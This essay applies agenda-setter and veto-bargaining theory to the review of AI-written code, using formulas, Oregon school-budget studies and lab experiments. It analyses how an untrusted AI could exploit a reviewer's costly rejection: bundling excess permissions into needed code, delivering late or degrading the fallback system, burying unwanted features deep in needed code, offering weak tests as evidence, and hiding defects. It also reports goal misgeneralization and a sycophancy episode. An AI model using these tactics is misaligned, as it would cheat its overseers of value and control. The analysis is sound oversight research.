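# How the cost of rejecting an AI's output gives the AI leverage over its reviewer

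## Accept-or-reject review and what happens after a rejection

In accept-or-reject review, one party produces a finished piece of work and another can only approve it or turn it down. Many organisations now review work from AI systems in roughly this way. Suppose a team has to move its customer records out of an old database by Friday, when the contract for that database ends, and asks an AI to write the migration code. The code arrives on Thursday. It moves the records correctly in a trial run, but it also gives the migration program permanent administrator rights over the new database, though the program needs them for only one night. Nobody on the team likes this, but removing those rights would mean rewriting most of the code. The team can either merge the code into the working system or refuse it.

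If the team refuses, it has to pay a penalty rate to keep the old database for another month, take two engineers off other work for a week to write the migration by hand, and postpone a product launch that needs the new database. So the team merges the code. It accepts the administrator rights because of a contract, a staffing plan and a launch date, none of which affects whether the code is good. If the contract had run until December, the same people would probably have refused the same code.

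The team saw the problem. Much of the work on overseeing AI concerns detection, or finding flaws that a reviewer would miss. Detection is a separate difficulty, because a costly rejection gives the AI just as much leverage over a reviewer who misses nothing.

### A veto compared with a choice

Because the AI's migration code is the only offer, it only has to be better than what happens if the team rejects it. The worse that outcome is, the worse the code can be and still be accepted. If three independent contractors had each submitted code, the team could have picked the best, and a contractor who added unwanted administrator rights would have risked losing to one who had not. Having the AI offer three versions doesn't help much, because it can put the administrator rights in all of them, and the team could then avoid those rights only by rejecting all three.

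The proposer is the party that makes the offer, here the AI, and the reviewer is the person, team or system that may accept or reject it. The reversion outcome is what happens if the reviewer rejects. In the example, the records stay where they are and engineers write the code later. That outcome may be good in itself, since code written by hand may turn out well, but the reviewer also bears a rejection cost, which is everything it loses by rejecting, such as the penalty, the week of labour and the late launch. The effective reversion point is the value of the reversion outcome minus the rejection cost. A reviewer that follows its own interests accepts anything worth at least that much, and a proposer that knows this has no need to offer more.

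In practice, code reviewers can do more than accept or reject. They can leave comments, ask for changes and edit lines themselves, and a reviewer who can delete the offending part in five minutes is not in the team's position. But a request for changes goes back to the same proposer, and editing by hand takes time that the reviewer is already short of. The pure veto is best seen as a limiting case. A review gets closer to it as the deadline approaches and as more of the work depends on the part the reviewer dislikes.

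### The setter model

The idea comes from the economics of government. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the American economist William Niskanen proposed a theory of why public agencies grow too large and exploit the bodies that fund them. He assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget available, which a sponsor such as a legislature pays as a lump sum for the bureau's output (The Monkey Cage, *The synergy of practice and theory*, 2013). Welfare economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures.

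The lump sum gives the bureau its advantage. A customer who buys by the unit stops when one more unit is worth less than it costs. A sponsor offered one package at one price can only decide whether the whole package is better than nothing, so the bureau can keep adding units that cost more than they are worth until the losses on them cancel the gain from the earlier ones. Under Niskanen's assumptions, a bureau may produce up to twice as much as a competitive industry would.

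*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum in which an official, the agenda setter, proposes a level of public spending and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set at a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's level or zero. The official wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters prefer. If other people could make competing proposals, majority voting would tend towards the median voter's preferred amount. Because only the official can propose, the official asks for the largest amount that a majority still prefers to the fallback. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's preferred amount, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and often raises it.

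In their bridge example, a highway department offers to replace an old bridge, and building the new one means destroying the old. On a standard cost-benefit analysis, if the project is worth doing at all, the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. In the model, however, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend. If it is bad enough, they approve a new bridge that every voter would prefer to be cheaper. The migration team is in a similar position to these voters, because its alternative to accepting the AI's output is an expiring database.

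Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a reform that the US Congress was then considering, which aimed to cut waste by making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. They argued that it could strengthen the agencies, because a committee overloaded with reviews would approve a large budget rather than let a programme it needed go to zero. They also argued that a fallback above zero would control spending on important programmes better. They found that most voters may be better off when the official can impose some tax without asking them, since a no vote then leaves a working service in place. If the same reasoning holds for AI, requiring a person to approve every change gives little protection to an organisation that has no usable fallback.

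Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, named the fallback the "reversion point" and extended the analysis to uncertain turnout and to a series of elections. Oregon's school-budget votes offered a natural test. Rosenthal (1990) reviewed the later research in *The Setter Model*, whose title is the name the theory still has. Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and some of that structure fits AI work badly. The law prevents the official from changing the fallback, but an AI can make the reviewer's fallback worse by delivering late or by altering the old system while building the new one. Voters also know what budget they are voting on, while a reviewer may not know everything that is in the code.

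The original model also allows only one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who can propose repeatedly, fitting each proposal to what earlier votes have put in place. They proved that she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. The theorem requires a condition they call manipulability, which depends on disagreement among voters because the setter needs to find a different majority for each step. A lone reviewer with settled preferences can still strengthen its position by improving its fallback, since every step has to leave that reviewer at least as well off as before. A committee whose members want different things may be more exposed to repeated proposals.

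### How much AI-written code passes through people

Early coding assistants suggested a line or two at a time, and the programmer kept what was useful. An agent, an AI system that works over many steps by itself, produces a complete change to the software. The reviewer did not see most of the decisions behind it and often has no second version to compare it with.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Engineers approve this code, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, describes them as increasingly reviewers rather than coders. One of Pichai's examples is a code migration that agents and engineers together finished six times faster than engineers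 alone could have a year earlier. The speed-up gives a rough idea of the time lost by rejecting the AI's work, since a team with only its own engineers to fall back on returns to something like the slower rate.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, likewise finds that automation has reached some components of AI research and development but that "humans remain involved".

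Many of the changes counted in the 88% figure were presumably never take-it-or-leave-it offers, because someone who steers an AI while it works has more influence than someone who sees only the result. Pichai's phrase, code that AI generates and engineers approve, comes closer to describing a veto, but it doesn't specify how often the engineers edited the code or sent it back. The figures establish that most AI-written code at Google still passes through people before it is used, but not how strong a position those people are in.

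In other settings, the person may come in even later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Alongside the disclosure, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish such shares together with a measure of how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do. Publishing both makes sense, because a reviewer who can only accept or reject the output can't intervene midway. The volume of AI output also keeps growing, and *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) identifies reviewing as the next bottleneck in software production.

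### Why the proposer may have other aims

A costly rejection does little harm if the proposer is trying to give the reviewer the best work it can. The team would then get good code on Thursday whether or not it was in a position to refuse it. A costly rejection is a problem when the proposer is untrusted, meaning that its aims may, as far as the reviewer can tell, conflict with the reviewer's. From the code alone, the team cannot tell whether the administrator rights are an honest mistake or serve some purpose, and it has to decide by Friday. Aims can also conflict without malice, as with Romer and Rosenthal's typical setter, a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the town and will still press for more than the town wants.

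An AI may have learned the wrong goal in training. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this misalignment and discusses it separately from misuse, in which people use a system for harmful ends. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the rewarded behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end. A coding model could similarly learn to collect broad permissions because programs with broad permissions failed less often during its training. People would take this unintended behaviour for competence until someone objected to the permissions.

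Training can also reward approval itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Before the release, small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

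The episode concerned conversation rather than code, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, it shows that approval and quality can diverge in a product with a very large number of users. In accept-or-reject review, a model that is rewarded whenever a reviewer accepts its work earns nothing extra for work that is better than acceptable, so training does not push it past that level. If the reviewers whose decisions supplied the training signal were short of time, the bar for acceptable work will have been low. Such a model can settle near the effective reversion point without wanting anything from the reviewer.

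The last possibility involves the supplier, the company that trains the model, writes its standing instructions and sells access to it. This case is the closest to Niskanen's bureau, and it doesn't require the AI to have any aims. A supplier earns more if the code its model writes calls the supplier's own paid services, or if the code is so long and peculiar that only the same model can maintain it cheaply. This argument rests on incentives, and a supplier that cares about its reputation also has an incentive to avoid such a pattern, because customers who notice it may leave. But leaving is also a form of rejection, and it costs more with every system the customer has already built on the supplier's services.

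## How a rejection cost turns into concessions

In July 1993 the British House of Commons voted twice on the same policy and reached opposite results. John Major's Conservative government wanted to adopt the Maastricht Treaty on European Union but stay out of its chapter on workers' rights. The main opposition parties generally favoured the treaty but objected to the exemption, while about twenty Conservative MPs objected to giving European institutions more authority. Together they defeated the government's motion. Major then held a second vote on the policy as a vote of confidence and said that if he lost, he would call an election, which polls showed the Conservatives would lose. The Conservative rebels backed him, and he won by 339 votes to 299.

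Defeat would have left policy unchanged in both of Major's votes, but in the second he had added a cost to voting no. Huber (1996), in *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies*, models such votes formally. In the model, a member of the majority accepts any policy worth at least as much to that member as the status quo minus c, the cost of bringing the government down. The prime minister makes the last proposal, and can choose one that leaves members worse off than the status quo by up to c. Huber describes this as extracting the cost "in policy currency". The migration team's AI can do the same without creating a cost, because the expiring contract already imposes one.

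### Outputs on a line

We can see how far a given cost moves the outcome by placing every possible output on a line, as *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) does for bills that a president may veto. The output the reviewer likes best is at 0, and the one the AI likes best is at A, a positive number. In the migration example, the line could measure how much access the migration program keeps. At 0, the program has the rights it needs for one night. Above 0, it has more rights for longer, and below 0, it has too few to move all the records. The reversion outcome is also a point on the line, q, which need not be 0, because engineers who write the code by hand in a hurry may not get the permissions exactly right either.

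Suppose that the reviewer's loss grows in proportion to the distance from 0. An output at x then costs the reviewer |x|, the distance in either direction. Rejecting costs |q|, for ending up at q, plus the rejection cost c. The reviewer accepts x whenever

|x| ≤ |q| + c

and the AI, which wants to get as close to A as it can, proposes min(A, |q| + c), the smaller of the two. Cameron and McCarty's president pays nothing for a veto, so he accepts anything between the status quo and its mirror image on the other side of his ideal. A rejection cost widens that range by c at each end. Once the range includes A, the AI gets exactly what it wants and a higher cost adds nothing. If A is close to 0, this happens almost at once, which is why a costly rejection does little harm when aims agree.

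Economists often assume a quadratic loss instead, so that an output twice as far from the ideal is four times as bad. The reviewer then accepts x when x² ≤ q² + c, and the AI proposes min(A, √(q² + c)). With A = 10, the two assumptions give these proposals:

| Reversion outcome q | Rejection cost c | Proposal, linear loss | Proposal, quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
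| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.61 |

With a quadratic loss and a perfect fallback, the first unit of cost moves the proposal from 0 to 1, and the next three together move it only from 1 to 2. With a fallback at 3, the first unit moves it by only 0.16. The difference arises because a quadratic loss is almost flat near the ideal, so a reviewer with a perfect fallback will accept a fairly large departure to avoid a small cost. Even an excellent fallback therefore leaves the AI some room to move away from the reviewer's ideal if using the fallback has a cost, and the first bit of cost adds the most room.

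In every row where c is positive, the reviewer ends up exactly c worse off, by its own valuation, than if it could get the reversion outcome at no cost. The actual loss could be larger if that valuation is wrong. A team that considers slightly broad permissions nearly harmless will concede many of them, and it may later discover that one of them let the program delete the backups.

### The same cost in units of value

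Distances are hard to compare with a penalty rate or a week of labour, so it helps to restate the model in units of value. Let V be what the output would be worth to the reviewer if the AI diverted nothing, and let s be the diverted value, the part the AI turns to its own ends at the reviewer's expense. The reviewer accepts if V − s is at least F − c, where F is the value of the reversion outcome before the costs of rejecting. The most the AI can divert is therefore

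s = V − F + c.

In the migration example, with values in thousands of dollars, clean code by Friday is worth V = 100 to the team. Code that its engineers write by hand is worth F = 70, and rejecting the AI's code costs c = 20 through the penalty rate, the lost week and the late launch. The effective reversion point is r = F − c = 50, so the AI can divert s = V − r = 50, half of what its code could have been worth. The team would still merge the code if the administrator rights did that much damage, including the work of removing them later.

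The AI could take 30 of the 50 even if there were no rejection cost, because its code is worth 30 more than the fallback (V − F) and a sole proposer can keep all of that improvement. The other 20 is the rejection cost, which adds to the diverted value one for one. If the team lost only the 30, it would be as well off as it would have been without the AI. Because it waited for the AI's code, it loses the 20 as well and ends up with 50, when it could have had 70 by starting by hand early enough to finish by Friday.

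A rejection cost affects the AI's leverage in the same way as a worse old bridge does in Romer and Rosenthal's example. Adding 20 to c has the same effect on r as taking 20 off F, and the leverage depends only on r and V.

### Accepting a risk

So far the team has known what it was giving up. More often it would only suspect that something was wrong. Let p be the chance that the output is bad and L the loss if it is. The reviewer accepts if V − pL is at least F − c, that is, as long as

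p ≤ (V − F + c) / L.

If a bad output means a leaked customer database and L = 500, the limit is 50/500, or 10%. If rejecting were free, the limit would be 30/500, or 6%. A team that puts the risk at 8% would therefore reject the code in a quiet month but merge it in the week of the deadline, even though it had learned nothing new about the code.

The team estimates p, but the AI supplies much of the evidence, since it usually writes the explanation of its code and often the tests too. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds this sort of evidence to the setter model. The proposer chooses both a proposal and an experiment that informs the reviewer about it. The proposer does best with either no experiment or one with two possible results. If it expects its aims to differ enough from the reviewer's, it reveals part of the truth and so gets more of what it wants.

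A rejection cost makes that persuasion easier. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 15% chance that the code is bad, which is too high for it to accept the code. The AI offers a test that all good code passes and some bad code fails. Without a rejection cost, a pass has to bring the team's estimate down to 6%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the test can then let through at most 36% of bad code. With a rejection cost of 20, a pass only has to bring the estimate down to 10%, so the test can let through up to 63%. The AI doesn't deceive the team, which knows how weak the test is but still accepts code that passes because the rejection cost is so high.

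### When the AI does not know the threshold

All this assumes that the AI knows r exactly. If it does, the reviewer never rejects anything, because the AI never offers anything the reviewer would refuse. Cameron and McCarty derive this for presidents and conclude that nobody can infer the extent of veto power from how often presidents use it. Similarly, nobody can infer an AI's leverage from an unbroken record of approvals, because an AI that always does its best and one that takes 50 every time would both have that record.

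Rejections appear when the AI has to guess. Suppose it knows only that r lies somewhere between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely. If it diverts s, the output leaves the reviewer with 100 − s, and the reviewer accepts if r is no higher than that. For any s between 20 and 60, the chance of acceptance is (60 − s)/40. The AI gets nothing from a rejection, so on average it gets

s × (60 − s) / 40

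which is largest at s = 30. The reviewer accepts three times in four, and the AI averages 22.5, compared with the 20 it could have taken without any risk.

Suppose the reviewer's cost of rejecting an output, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 60. The AI chooses how much to divert, s, without knowing r, and the reviewer accepts if s is no more than r. The AI's best choice is s = 30, even though the reviewer then rejects one output in four. The AI's uncertainty gives the reviewer some protection, since an AI that knew r each time would take 40 on average, but every accepted output still carries a diversion of 30. If r rises by 20 in every case, it lies between 40 and 80, and the AI's best choice becomes s = 40, which every reviewer accepts. The diversion has grown by a third, but a manager who judged the AI by its approval record would think it had improved, because the rejection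 rate has dropped from 25% to zero.

Cameron and McCarty give a starker case. Congress wants policy at 1, the status quo is 0, and the president's ideal is either 0.25 or 0.6. A president with an ideal of 0.25 accepts bills up to 0.5, while one with an ideal of 0.6 would sign even a bill at 1. Congress does best to propose 1 as long as the chance of facing the 0.25 president is no more than one half. It may then face a veto nearly half the time, but otherwise it gets everything it wants. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, finds the same choice between a safe and a risky offer when the setter has only one attempt, and shows that the chance to revise a rejected offer can help or hurt the setter.

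An AI's supplier may also lose something when customers reject its work, but in Huber's model such losses give the reviewer no bargaining power. However much the prime minister fears losing office, the majority can't credibly threaten to vote down a policy that it prefers to the consequences of voting it down. The proposer's own losses matter only when it is unsure of r. In the example with r between 40 and 80, if the AI's side loses k from each rejection, its best diversion falls from 30 to 30 − k/2, reaching the safe level of 20 when k = 20. A supplier's concern for its reputation can therefore limit how much its model diverts, but it has much less effect if the model can work out each customer's threshold.

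Reviewers may reveal the threshold themselves. A team that mentions the end of the database contract in its request has told the AI much of c. Language models acting for a buyer can also reveal their limits. In the simulated marketplace of *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), 62% of an untrained buyer model's opening messages revealed the most it would pay or stated its budget. Its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its behaviour earns, reduced the average to 36%. Price negotiation is very different from code review, but an organisation that uses a language model as a reviewer should check whether the model reveals deadlines in the same way.

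### Where the assumptions fail

Rosenthal pointed out that predicting the result of agenda control requires specifying what each side wants, the rules of the process, how voters behave and what everyone knows. The formulas above rest on assumptions about each of these, and several of those assumptions don't match AI review.

They assume that the AI's aims conflict with the reviewer's. An AI might instead want something that leaves the reviewer no worse off, and then s is zero however much leverage the AI has. They also assume a single proposer. A competing offer would protect the team unless it came from a copy of the same model with the same aims.

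The AI's leverage also depends on the number of reviewers. In Huber's model, every member of the majority can bring the government down, so the prime minister's policy must be acceptable to all of them. If the migration code also needed approval from a security officer whose department would lose nothing from the late launch, the AI would have to meet that officer's higher threshold. The officer would also reject some code that the organisation as a whole would be better off accepting.

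A right to amend helps less if the proposer still moves last. In March 1995, members of the Italian lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to an austerity budget, and the house adopted several expensive ones. The prime minister, Lamberto Dini, then called a confidence vote on a version without them, and it passed. Asking an AI for changes can go the same way, because the reviewer has less time left when the next version arrives. The reviewer is better off making the last edit itself. If removing the diversion takes effort e, the reviewer will remove it whenever s is larger than e, so the AI can divert no more than e. That effort is large for the migration code. An AI with aims of its own would benefit from embedding whatever it wants to keep deep in the part the reviewer needs.

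The weakest assumption seems to be that the proposer cannot change the reversion outcome. Each unit by which an AI lowers F or raises c, for instance by delivering late, lets it divert one more unit. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) argues that Romer and Rosenthal underestimate agenda setters' power because they leave out setters' ability to punish opponents later.

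Dahm and Glazer give an example in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (2012), an earlier draft of their published paper. A setter proposes to tax each of 100 districts $10,000 and keep the whole $1 million. In the next period he will tax them again but pay $10,001 each to 51 legislators, leaving out anyone who opposed him the first time. Suppose 99 legislators vote yes, so the last one can't change the result. Voting no brings a certain loss of $10,000 in the next period, while voting yes brings an expected loss of $4,899.49. So all 100 can end up voting for a policy that takes $10,000 from each district and gives nothing back. The published version shows that a legislator may vote this way even when the vote is decisive.

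It is harder to do this to a lone reviewer. The setter can pass the second policy without the vote of the legislator he punishes, but an AI needs the lone reviewer to accept its next output. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) includes a proof that a party with a veto can always secure its veto payoff when the same proposal keeps coming back. But if proposals that favour the party alternate with proposals that hurt it, the party can end up accepting less today than a veto would give it, so as not to lose the favourable ones. A team that depends on one AI for next month's work could be in that position if the AI usually leaves it something above r. In the example with r between 40 and 80, the AI does so for most of the reviewers who accept.

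### Losses the reviewer cannot see

The effective reversion point limits only the losses that the reviewer counts when deciding whether to reject. In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) studied voters who know the status quo but are unsure what the setter has proposed and what the setter wants. If they get no further information, the content of the proposal cannot affect their votes, so the setter has no reason to moderate it. The setter then proposes its ideal policy, and the voters choose between that and the status quo.

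Suppose the migration code contains a defect that no reviewer would find or suspect, and that the defect gains the AI's side h and loses the team the same amount. The team compares V − s with r and accepts, but it gets V − s − h. Code that looks worth 90 could be worth −400. A better fallback or a lower rejection cost wouldn't reduce this loss unless it led the team to reject code that looked fine.

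If the team suspects that the code may be bad, its loss is limited again, but only on average. With L = 500 and a correct estimate of the risk, its expected loss from bad code is never more than 50. If accepted code turns out to be bad, the team still loses all 500, and if the team has underestimated the risk, even the average can exceed 50. Lupia's remedy is to give voters signals that are easy to obtain, such as an endorsement from a reliable person who says which side of the status quo the proposal is on. A separate scan of the code for unexpected network connections could similarly reveal part of the hidden loss, which the team could then weigh against r.

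### Whether leverage needs intent

The formulas contain no term for intent. They require a proposer whose outputs serve some other end as far as acceptance allows, and training can produce such a proposer without anything like a plan. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy products from another model. The buyer's reward for a deal was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, and a failed negotiation earned it zero. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the seller could not go below cost.

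Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower. In the next eight rounds it went too low, and negotiations often ended in deadlock. It then recovered by learning to persuade, and eventually captured more of the gap than models over ten times its size. The deadlocks resemble the rejections in the guessing example, because in both cases the proposer asks for too much and then adjusts. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports similar learning in a seller that was trained only on economic outcomes and began probing buyers to find those who would pay most.

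Both experiments rewarded taking value from the other side. A reward for approval alone gives the model no reason to make good work worse. It only stops giving the model a reason to improve the work once reviewers accept it. With r between 40 and 80, that happens when the output is worth 80 to them, because even the most demanding reviewer then accepts.

Outputs fall to that level only if some other incentive pushes them there. That incentive might favor work that is shorter and uses fewer resources, or broad permissions that make programs fail less often in training. If the reward is a for each acceptance plus whatever such a shortcut brings in, the best diversion, s, is 30 − a/2, the same formula as for a supplier that loses k from each rejection. With a strong approval reward, s stays at 20, and with a weak one it can approach 30. If the reviewers in training were under pressure and their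 thresholds lay between 20 and 60, s settles at 40 however strong the approval reward is. The model could then keep taking the concessions that rushed reviewers made, even when it works for people who have plenty of time.

An AI that had only learned an average threshold in this way would divert as much in a quiet month as in a deadline week. If its work got worse whenever the request mentioned a deadline, even though the AI had just as much time, it would be responding to the particular reviewer's position. That would make it more dangerous but wouldn't prove intent, since training can also teach a model to treat a mentioned deadline as a sign that lower quality will be accepted.

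## Tests of the mechanism with voters, laboratory subjects and language models

If the model is right, a reviewer with a worse reversion outcome will accept a worse proposal. A good test needs many similar proposers and reviewers who differ mainly in what happens after a rejection. Oregon's school districts in the 1970s and 1980s came fairly close to providing such a test, with real budgets at stake. Laboratory experiments control the conditions better, but their subjects play for small sums. Recent experiments have put language models in both roles.

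### Oregon's school-budget votes

In the early 1970s, an Oregon school district could spend a certain amount each year without voter approval. Rules in the state constitution largely determined that amount, and in many districts it was too little to run the schools. To spend more, school officials had to put a budget to a local vote, and voters could only say yes or no. If voters rejected it, officials could try again, up to six times in the year, but the fallback amount stayed the same. In some districts, failed votes closed the schools for several months.

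In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how much voters in each district would want to spend, given family incomes, the local tax cost of schooling and the number of pupils per family. They then examined how far the reversion moved the officials' proposals away from that amount.

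Their model includes a threat threshold, the fallback level below which schools can't stay open. They estimated it at about $211 per pupil, with a standard error of about $38. Proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below the threshold than in otherwise similar districts just above it. The average proposal was $957 per pupil, so the gap was more than $100 per pupil.

Ladha and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that proposals stop rising once the fallback is below the threshold. The assumption is reasonable, since a school can't open on either $50 or $100 per pupil. It matters for the formula s = V − F + c because money spent on a fallback that still doesn't work adds nothing to F. If the migration team trains one engineer on the old database when the job needs two, the money it spends doesn't improve its position.

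Above the threshold, the estimated proposals rose as the fallback improved, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts that they keep falling. Uncertainty about turnout may explain this, because an official who will have a decent budget even if voters reject the proposal has less to lose by proposing a large budget.

Voters responded to how much officials asked for. Ladha and colleagues calculated that in an average district, asking for $50 too much per pupil would cut the expected yes vote at the first election from 53.5% to 44.6%, turning a narrow win into a defeat. Officials seldom misjudged by that much, and their typical error was under 6%, so they knew their voters' limits well, though not perfectly. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth.

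Districts cut their budgets very little after voters rejected them. In the 42 districts that voted a second time, the average proposal fell only from $985 to $973. Sixteen districts proposed the same budget again, three raised it slightly, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Most of these second proposals still passed. Ladha and colleagues suspect that the threat of closure brought more supporters to the polls. They cite Rubinfeld's 1977 study of a Michigan district where a budget lost and an identical one then passed, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose, so some people may have changed their minds as closure came nearer.

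Turnout can't vary when one person reviews the code, so only that last effect applies to a lone reviewer, who sends code back and gets nearly the same code a day closer to the deadline. The Oregon data can't show how strong this effect is because they don't track individual voters from one election to the next.

Later elections provide similar evidence. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon districts that held referenda between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts relied on inadequate fallback budgets, and on the implied threat of closing schools, to get more spending than the median voter wanted.

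The Oregon studies support the direction of the effect and the importance of having a fallback that works at all. They don't measure how much an AI could divert, because the extra 14.3% went to schools and voters presumably got something for it.

### The reversion that voters believed in

State aid was part of what a district could spend after a failed vote. The aid alone averaged $229 per pupil, so nearly every district would have been above the $211 threshold if voters had counted it. The proposals did not fit that pattern. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked 97% of the aid, and could not rule out that voters overlooked all of it.

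A district with $150 per pupil of its own money and the average amount of aid would have had $379 per pupil after a failed vote. Its voters behaved as if it would have only $150 and the schools would have to close, so officials could ask for more.

Voters' ignorance of the aid also let officials add it to whatever local budget the voters approved, which by itself raised proposed spending by about 30%. The effect on the perceived reversion then added as much as 14.3% in many districts. But nobody had asked these voters what they knew. The 97% is inferred from how budgets varied with aid, and anything else that made grants add to spending would have produced a similar number.

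A reviewer of AI output likewise acts on the effective reversion point they believe in. Suppose the migration team has forgotten that an engineer wrote most of a migration script two years ago, so it puts F at 40 instead of 70 and r at 20 instead of 50. It will accept code from which the AI has diverted 80, although rejecting that code would have left it 30 better off. The team takes this loss even if it found every flaw in the code.

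A team that overrates its fallback will refuse code it should have accepted. But an untrusted AI gains only when the team underrates its fallback, and teams may well ask the AI itself how long the work would take by hand. Its answer then becomes part of the perceived reversion. Even a rough estimate from the engineers who would have to do the work is safer.

### The 1987 safety net

In the 1971–72 data, districts with low fallbacks may have differed from the others in ways that the statistical analysis didn't account for. A later change in the law provided a better comparison. In May 1987 Oregonians voted 56% to 44%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*, to let school districts keep levying property taxes up to the last amount their voters had approved, so a no vote now left a district with roughly the previous year's budget.

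Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared school-budget votes before and after the 1987 change. Before 1987, the reversion was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They found that the higher reversion "sharply limited" officials' ability to use it as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

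The reform changed the fallback but left officials with the sole right to propose, so this comparison is the closest thing in the Oregon evidence to a direct test of the mechanism. It is also useful in practice, because the reform did not require anyone to find better officials or read budgets more carefully. However, it compares different periods, and other things changed in those years, including the state's economy. The comparison ends in 1990, when voters passed Measure 5, which effectively ended local control of school finance, according to Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022).

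The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in September 1987 that voters had already put 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 pupils, on the new fallback. Failed votes had closed schools nine times between 1976 and the reform. The safety net, which critics called a "safety noose", kept schools open, but Hillsboro cut 50 teachers and all its sports, and La Grande lost its band, choir and drama.

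Hillsboro had also started the school year without buses, two weeks before its vote, and parents complained of blackmail. Whether the district meant to pressure them or was short of money, it had chosen which service to drop. Voters rejected the tax anyway. A proposer that runs the fallback can decide how painful it is and how soon people feel it. An AI that maintains the old database while it writes the migration code could make a similar choice, and the team might not find out.

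The fallback became less adequate the longer a district relied on it. Mathis (1989) reports in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that 48 districts were in the safety net by May 1989. Josephine County's district had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier and no physical-education, music or art teachers. State officials had to create a category called "All Options Exhausted" for eight districts that had spent their reserves to keep operating. A fallback at last year's level was good enough to weaken the officials' threat, but districts that used it every year moved back towards the position the reform was meant to end.

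### Setters in the laboratory

Experimenters can pay people according to the outcome, so they know what each person stands to gain. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) used this method to test whether a setter can push voters down to their reversion point. In one version, the setter made a single offer to a committee, and a no vote ended the session with a fixed status quo. In another, the setter could offer again, and in a third, any member could make proposals. Setters knew everyone's payoffs, while voters knew only their own.

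Committees with open proposals tended to settle on the median member's preferred outcome. Setters did better than that, whether they could make only one offer or try again, but they left the other members with much more than the theory predicts. Setters with only one offer did no better than those who could try again, although they should have been in a stronger position. Eavey and Miller concluded that a setter who controls the agenda can bargain with a voting body but cannot impose their favourite outcome on it.

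The result can be read in at least two ways. Palfrey (2005) took it as a sign that people care about fairness in his survey *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*. He also describes an earlier committee experiment by the same pair in which the fair outcome differed from the one majority rule should produce, and the committees chose the fair outcome in eight cases out of ten. Palfrey (2014) put more weight on the procedure in a later survey, *Experiments in Political Economy*. The subjects talked and haggled at length, so a persuasive member could change the result, and none of them could gain experience with the game. He knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment with modern methods.

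The haggling makes the experiment a poor model of a team that receives finished code the day before a deadline, though it may be a better model of ordinary code review, where people leave comments and discuss changes. Part of the shortfall may also have come from the setters holding back because they were in the same room as the people they were about to exploit. An AI with its own aims might not hold back.

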